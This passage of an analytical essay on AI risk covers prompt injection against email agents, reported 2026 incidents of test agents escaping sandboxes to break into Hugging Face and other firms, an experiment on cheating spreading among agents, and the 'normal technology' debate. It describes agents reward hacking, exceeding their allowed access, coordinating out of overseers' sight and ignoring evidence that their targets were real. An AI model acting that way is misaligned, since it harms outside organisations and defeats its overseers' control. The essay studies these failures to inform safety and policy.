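The NCSC found that the weaknesses were not new. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy and fairly easy to detect. The specialists judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen.

That judgment is reassuring about what attackers can do, but less so about what will happen, because many organizations, like the victims of the WannaCry worm in 2017, do not follow good practice. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organizations had previously tolerated. A forgotten password or key may have sat on a server for years without trouble because no human attacker had time to look for it, and its owner could easily have taken the lack of trouble as a sign that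 it was safe.

The judgment also covers only the attacks seen by November. A week later, the Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, which followed many of the recommended practices, in every run they completed. The same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice may stop nearly all attacks that use cheap open models but not be enough against the strongest models if attackers obtain them without safeguards.

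For now those safeguards matter a great deal. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the highest level in its own safety rules. It later released the model with additional protections. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of producing at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

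The fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks has partly come true. Attacks have increased, mostly through familiar methods. Safeguards have probably kept most attackers from using the strongest models, but nobody yet knows how much harm this has prevented. AI-assisted cyberattacks could become an absorbed risk if organizations fix their weaknesses faster than attackers gain access to better models, but David Chismon, one of the NCSC specialists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

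### What a mistaken warning says about later models

OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2 in 2019 is a reason to distrust predictions about when a model will become dangerous, especially predictions based on guesses about what criminals will want. Its staff knew that GPT-2 could write a fake article, but not whether anyone would find that useful. People had already been writing fake news cheaply for years, and someone still had to pick out GPT-2's better outputs.

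The mistake is much weaker evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Years of public access to GPT-2 are good evidence about GPT-2 and models of about the same ability, just as the shuttle's launches in mild weather were evidence about launches in mild weather. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it attacked the Zero Energy network, and anyone who had judged GPT-6 Astra by that record would have wrongly expected the network to hold.

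## AI agents with known faults in everyday use

GPT-2 could only write text, but companies now use its successors as AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as reading a user's email, editing files or running programs. Developers know of faults in these agents that nobody has fully fixed, though the faults usually do no damage. Some writers have asked whether people are getting used to these faults as NASA got used to the O-ring faults before 1986.

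### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The best-known fault is prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a language model ignore its safety rules. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives simple examples, such as telling a chatbot to pretend it has no rules.

For agents, the larger danger is text from strangers. Suppose an agent sorts its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message with instructions to forward all recent invoices to a certain address. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one run of text and has no reliable way to distinguish the parts it should follow, so it may well forward the invoices.

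When developers block particular wordings, attackers can find new ones. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a warning that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Nine months later, a draft paper on security policy by Educated Guesswork (2026) stated that nobody yet knew how to eliminate the risk entirely.

Users can limit the damage. The essay on Fowler's site recommends that they run agents in closed-off containers, review the agents' work in small steps, and split up tasks so that no step combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. These precautions take time and make an agent less useful, so people are tempted to skip them when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

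### Rehberger's argument

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's term to this temptation in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses it for a gradual over-reliance on language models' output, especially when the models work as agents. He considers the model an unreliable part of any system, so security has to come from controls outside it. But companies increasingly let agents act on text that nobody has checked. Willison (2025) quotes the essay at length in a short post of the same title. According to him, Rehberger thinks companies lower their guard because "it worked last time", and mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

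daily.dev's summary of the essay lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as vendors that acknowledge such weaknesses but release the products anyway under pressure from competitors. NASA's engineers had also reported the erosion openly.

Rehberger argues from examples and does not measure whether companies gave agents more freedom because nothing had gone wrong, or because the agents had become more useful or harder to trick. He is clearly right that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and it is even weaker for agents than it was for the shuttle. Every launch put the O-rings under pressure, but an agent that has handled only honest emails has never faced a dishonest one. If it has handled 10,000 without a failure, its failure rate on honest email is probably below 0.03 percent by the rule of three, but we can't infer from that how it would respond to an attack. Attackers also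 choose when to strike, and they have more reason to once agents can reach something worth stealing.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, asked in a post whether anyone would care before a headline-grabbing case caused real economic harm. Within eight months, a case made headlines in which agents broke into another company while trying to do well on a test. Willison had in mind agents tricked by outsiders, but no outsider had tricked these.

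### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began to look for the answers elsewhere. They used a shared software store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and searched other companies' systems for solutions.

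Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Most of the agents already had the right answers from cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no sign that users had received altered software.

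OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some agents on the internet | The people who handled later incidents did not learn how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board | Staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down the software store | Staff closed one route, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
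| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

The failure in late May closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because some people at OpenAI had the important facts but those who later had to act did not understand them. However, it is better described as a missed warning, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI declared the behaviour acceptable, as NASA's reviewers did with erosion, and the episode lasted about ten weeks rather than four years.

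OpenAI's use of safeguards is closer to what Rehberger had described. The company monitored the written reasoning of most agents its staff used for programming, but not that of the agents in this test. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Tests had seemed to need less protection than products, and nobody challenged that assumption as the models became much better at hacking.

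### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and over the next two months three other companies disclosed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests:

| Company | Disclosed | Explanation | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake | A model read several hundred rows of one company's data; another model's malicious software ran on 15 outside systems |
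| Meta | 5 August | The same kind of mistake | The model entered another company through a security flaw; Meta promised a full account |
| Google | 18 September | The model guessed passwords or found them in public files | None, according to Google, because the model stopped once it recognized a real company |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw, whereas the Anthropic and Meta models used a connection that people had left open by accident. The cases are also not fully independent, because the outside testing company Irregular ran the tests involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its mistakes may account for many of the cases.

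Anthropic changed its mind about why the models acted as they did once they were online, which a shared supplier does not explain. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models repeated this in their written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading after finding a fourth case, from January. It now thought the models had dismissed plain evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers replayed the worst case and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

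Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in the reports it publishes with new models, and it did not consider the incidents a new kind of failure. But it responded to the worse cases by raising its estimate of the danger, which NASA's reviewers had not done when the O-ring damage got worse.

Such failures were rare. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to the incidents it disclosed in July. A company that runs tests on this scale should still expect several failures.

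Not every company volunteered the information. Google had known of its cases since July but confirmed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Willison (2026), who keeps a running list. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software distribution service RubyGems in May, and had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. The public record therefore probably leaves out some incidents, and nobody outside the companies can say how many.

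### How cheating spreads among agents

OpenAI found that its agents had adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) examines this kind of influence under controlled conditions. It describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The design and predictions for each experiment were written down in advance.

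The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade them to get around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw one of those cheats still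 cheated.

Warnings worked best before the check had accepted anything. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one labelled "accepted". Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem the night before Challenger's launch, when they objected to a risk that reviewers had been accepting for years.

The resemblance to NASA is limited in other ways. Vaid's agents broke a rule they could see, which is closer to the misconduct that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. Vaid acknowledges that some may simply have copied code that worked. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 percent of the others, but the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. NASA's lower standard, by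 contrast, lasted for years because people kept citing it in reviews. A lower standard could also last among agents if accepted cheats stayed in the code or records that later agents read.

Not all models behave this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid used a single OpenAI model in most of the experiments, planted the first cheat in most of them and set only programming problems, so the 94 percent figure may not be typical of agents at work. The study is still good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in groups.

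### Pauses, new rules and inquiries

The companies did far more about these incidents than NASA did about the O-rings. They published long accounts of their own mistakes. OpenAI also let three researchers work on its premises for a total of six days and publish *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic for an investigation of at least eight weeks.

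For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA's managers had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop.

These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run) had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The emergency stop had also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped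 containment* (2026).

The pause lasted until 1 October. It was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company said it expected to need more (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Nobody had found serious harm from the September escape, so the pause is probably the best evidence that a developer will stop work because of a warning alone, as NASA did after the near miss with foam in 2005.

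OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also wants a written safety case before each major training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, however, it calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

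Until the summer, the companies had mostly checked themselves. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards before a more serious incident occurs. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. None of these inquiries has produced a finding yet.

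### Telling drift from learning

Vaughan could trace NASA's drift because NASA had a written standard of zero erosion. AI developers' standards are newer and much less exact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks, and for a model that reaches "Critical" it must also do this during development.

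This standard has had some effect. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra when the company could not rule out that the model was critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so the company could accept more risk over time without changing the standard's wording. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

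OpenAI also expects to revise its rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the older document reflects "evolving practices". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a plan for limits that all developers would share and that would change as confidence in safety grew. That could be sensible, since nobody in 2025 knew enough to write permanent rules, but it depends on where the confidence comes from. The rules for recombinant DNA loosened because specialists had come to understand the bacteria, but a year without an incident would not help anyone understand an AI model.

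A company would show drift if it loosened a threshold after each release that went well and cited the lack of incidents as its reason. Other signs would be shorter pauses after each similar incident, or staff who treated a new escape as routine because they had seen others. A company that was learning would base each change on a test that could have come out the other way, and would sometimes make its rules stricter. It would also keep old versions of its rules public, so that outsiders could compare a new model with the original standard as well as with the previous model.

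When Anthropic replayed its worst incident in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic called the lower rate concerning and cautioned that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems. But if the next model took such an action in 25 percent of runs and the company described that only as progress, it would be judging the model against the last result it had accepted, as NASA did with the O-rings.

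So far the developers have mostly tightened their rules, which is evidence against drift in their own laboratories. But that evidence is only a few months old and comes from a period when reporters, senators and regulators were watching. It is also weak evidence about the companies that use agents for everyday work, which were Rehberger's main concern. Those companies never had a standard of allowing no prompt injection, because the products were already vulnerable to it when they bought them. A better measure of drift for them is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. They are drifting if they let agents do more after each year without an incident while the agents' resistance to hidden instructions stays the same.

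OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared software store, and the agents that read them changed what they did. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thinks that personal agents connected by email and shared documents could pass on hostile instructions in the same way, like a computer worm.

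## Whether the historical record applies to advanced AI

Advanced AI would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including the research that produces better AI. No released system can do that yet. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 could break into another company, but they could not have run a company. Anyone judging the danger of advanced AI therefore has to decide how much to infer from earlier technologies.

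*AI as Normal Technology* makes the best case that we can learn a lot about advanced AI from the historical record. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal," they mean that it is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology in this sense can still have large effects, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

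Their argument separates steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organizations then adopt the products and gradually change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and the changes inside organizations usually take longest. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity's benefits showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganized the work.

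Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

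Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let them learn by crashing. Waymo, which had the most cautious reputation, now leads the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and closed. Card fraud similarly declined because the companies that could prevent it were losing money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. People can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still argue about what social media does to its users, as they did for decades about the harm from leaded petrol.

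If advanced AI spreads through hospitals, courts and power stations as slowly as electricity spread through factories, people will have time to notice and correct small failures. That would make AI much more likely to become an absorbed risk.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor ask for

The normalization argument concludes that AI needs no special response. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that conclusion, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along". They added that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world. In a favorable review, the legal review site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

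They mainly recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Examples include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and help for software makers who want to use AI to find flaws in their own products. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They think such policies would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few developers, much as companies now depend on a few cloud providers.

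In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that it was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its unforeseen abilities could justify extraordinary government controls. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing harm. They based their case instead on defence in cybersecurity, where automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and defenders have generally made better use of them than attackers.

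They did not expect this to happen by itself. They wrote that schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk". They called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview important but insufficient, since open-weight models were only months behind. They found governments' resilience efforts so far underwhelming. Congress and federal agencies had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

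Societies absorbed past risks when people worked to manage them, and the leading defenders of the historical comparison report that governments have barely started that work for AI. This is a problem for anyone who cites their work as a reason to relax. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and called resilience "the most neglected component today". They now expect AI to keep improving quickly. They think institutional reform is urgent because institutions have not kept up with the technology's fast progress in 2026.

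### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasters had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd had himself predicted rapid progress in 2025, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. Some of his comparisons are:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
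|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of a survey of AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
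| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers were more accurate. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

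Todd's explanation of his forecasting errors shows how the historical record can mislead. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the old average, so he often guessed halfway between them. The faster pace continued, so leaning towards the longer record made his forecasts worse, although it is usually sensible.

The most alarming well-known forecast has been one of the more accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that reach human-level intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves, according to Understanding AI's summary. Kokotajlo's group estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September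 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. But the scenario's most important events, in which AI takes over AI research and people may lose control of it, have not happened. The scenario's accuracy about earlier events makes these later ones more credible but does not show that they will happen.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's testable predictions is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the future is random and that skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026),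 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for a tie, but it would be wrong about forecasting if the programs pulled clearly ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues does not settle this, because participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in 2025 that small gifts to charity are a poor test. Nobody has run a good test, partly because persuading people to do themselves serious harm would be unethical.

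### Whether fast progress refutes slow adoption

Rapid progress in AI models does not by itself count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods had no speed limit. They would be wrong about adoption if the economy were changing as fast as the test scores, but so far it is not. AI is used for 5.7 percent of work tasks, which is more than forecasters expected but still a small share. Combined revenue of $100 billion a year is very large for two young companies, but it is less than a thousandth of world output. Todd agrees that AI has not yet greatly affected employment or economic growth. Thompson pointed out in May that American unemployment was below 5 percent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

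*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), similarly observes that people are taking up AI in daily life "in the most normal way imaginable". This supports only the weak form of the normalization argument, that people will get used to AI.

Adoption figures also leave out the places where speed matters most. Slow adoption by hospitals protects patients from faulty medical software, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using AI to attack the hospital. Armed forces may adopt AI quickly because they fear that their rivals will, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) reports that the leading companies are automating much of their research and engineering.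 It forecasts that each company's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands as the company adds AI systems.

The history of electricity's adoption is a good guide to when AI will change the average office, but a poor one to risks from a few laboratories or attackers, because those risks can arise before most offices have adopted AI.

### Systems that act and systems that build their successors

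Earlier technologies such as the dynamo could fail or people could misuse them, but they did not pursue goals. An AI agent can carry out a plan that neither its owner nor an attacker intended. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that earlier technologies helped people act on their decisions, while AI can increasingly make the decisions too. If so, the transition to AI could be unlike any earlier one even if it is slow.

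Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will remain in control because AI never competes with people alone, only with people who also use AI. The critic's best counterexample is chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov began to promote contests in which a person and a computer played as a team. For years such teams could beat the best computers, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. The critic replies that speed does not explain why computers now predict the shapes of proteins far better than people do. The history of chess shows that a partnership between people and computers can look stable for 15 years before the human stops being useful, though it does not show that other work will go the same way.

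The break-in at Hugging Face is difficult for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was still testing them. A defender of the guide could fairly reply that a test with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that Hugging Face caught the intruders with its own monitoring, the sort of outside defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But if a test can count as deployment, regulators cannot safely wait until a model goes on sale.

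The greatest departure from history would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. People used earlier computers to design better computers, but engineers did the thinking in each round, which limited how fast computers could improve. Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people may soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

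Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and have begun to test it by asking leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its progress on tasks that need judgment about what is worth doing. AI's success with hundreds of open mathematical problems is consistent with this, because mathematicians can state such problems exactly and check the proofs. But much of AI research is also easy to check, such as whether a change makes a model train faster, so AI could speed up research a great deal before it can write a good paper.

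People who study the question closely still disagree, but less than one might expect. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo saw an over 50 percent chance that AI ability would explode before 2029 and produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and did not expect full automation until around 2040. Both thought even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

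In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that his framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He was not very worried about this, because he thinks society would limit what such a system could do. But if the historical pattern applies only until a discontinuity occurs, nobody can use it to show that one won't occur.

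### How advanced AI compares with the earlier cases

The earlier cases differed in whether people saw early failures, had independent measurements, could stop, could undo the harm, and could make corrections fast enough. Some of these conditions are favorable for advanced AI and others are unfavorable.

AI systems have had many early failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to catch a badly behaved system long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, they say, its makers would shut it down at once. The events of 2026 partly support this, since AI companies published their agents' break-ins and tightened their rules. But this protection assumes that a dangerous system will also behave badly in tests. An AI model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, which an O-ring could not do. Narayanan and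 Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. Their critics doubt that such methods will keep up as the models improve. The historical cases can't help here, because none involved a technology that could mislead the people testing it.

The harm from today's agents ranges from easily reversible to permanent. A user can restore a deleted file, but nobody can undo the theft of data or recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that people can undo what agents do. Both sides would agree that losing control of a system more capable than its makers might be permanent, but they disagree about whether it could happen.

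Stopping has become harder. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, so a single company can stop for a few weeks. But an industry with revenue of $100 billion a year resembles the makers of leaded petrol in 1970 more than the biologists who paused their work in 1974. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match a leading model within months, so one country's pause would not last long. They conclude that governments should prepare for powerful AI to be widely available. Kokotajlo and Erdil concluded that if the world needs a treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

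Independent measurement is better than it was for lead or the shuttle, since government institutes and outside groups such as METR now test leading models, but much of it still depends on what companies choose to share. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released it, the code or the records of the run. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the agents had written the system or copied parts of it from the internet. Companies can also withhold the evidence needed to check reassuring claims about their systems.

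Correction has to keep pace with the danger, and the historical comparison is most worrying on this point. Companies can correct a faulty medical tool faster than hospitals adopt it. But AI became far better at attacking networks within a single year, and many organizations take longer than that to fix known weaknesses. Legislators take even longer to respond. By this measure, advanced AI currently looks more like the past disasters than the risks that society absorbed, though defenders can also use AI to make repairs faster.

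### Whether the fear of nuclear war was empty

John Mueller's list of failed warnings includes Hans Morgenthau's claim that nuclear war was unavoidable. Morgenthau was wrong to be so certain, but that does not mean there was little to fear.

Mueller has argued since the 1980s that leaders who remembered two world wars did not want to fight a third, and that they would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gives his argument some support, because both John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev looked for a way out and compromised to get it. If Mueller is right about motives, a deliberate nuclear war was never very likely.

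But some of the danger did not depend on what leaders wanted. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships dropping practice depth charges on him, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, is said to have talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Historians disagree about how close these events came to war. Petrov's superiors, for example, would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

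People also worked to reduce the danger. Engineers fitted coded locks to weapons, and the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963. Treaties helped bring the world's stock of warheads down from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Kapoor and Narayanan, who do not want the same approach for AI, write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

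The historical record alone cannot show whether a technology was safe or people were lucky. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so at least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. By the rule of three, the average risk could still have been as high as 3/77, or about 4 percent a year. Even at a considerable risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99⁷⁷, or 46 percent.

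Nuclear war is best described as a continuing risk that deterrence, treaties, technical safeguards and luck have held down. The nuclear case is therefore weak evidence that grave warnings prove wrong. Nuclear controls are also an imperfect model for controlling AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, while Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, but it may not work on a criminal with a copied model or an AI system that does not fear retaliation.

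### The selection problem

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to notice that the warnings had been right, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it. *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 article in *Risk Analysis* by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines this problem. It mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from the traces of past events.

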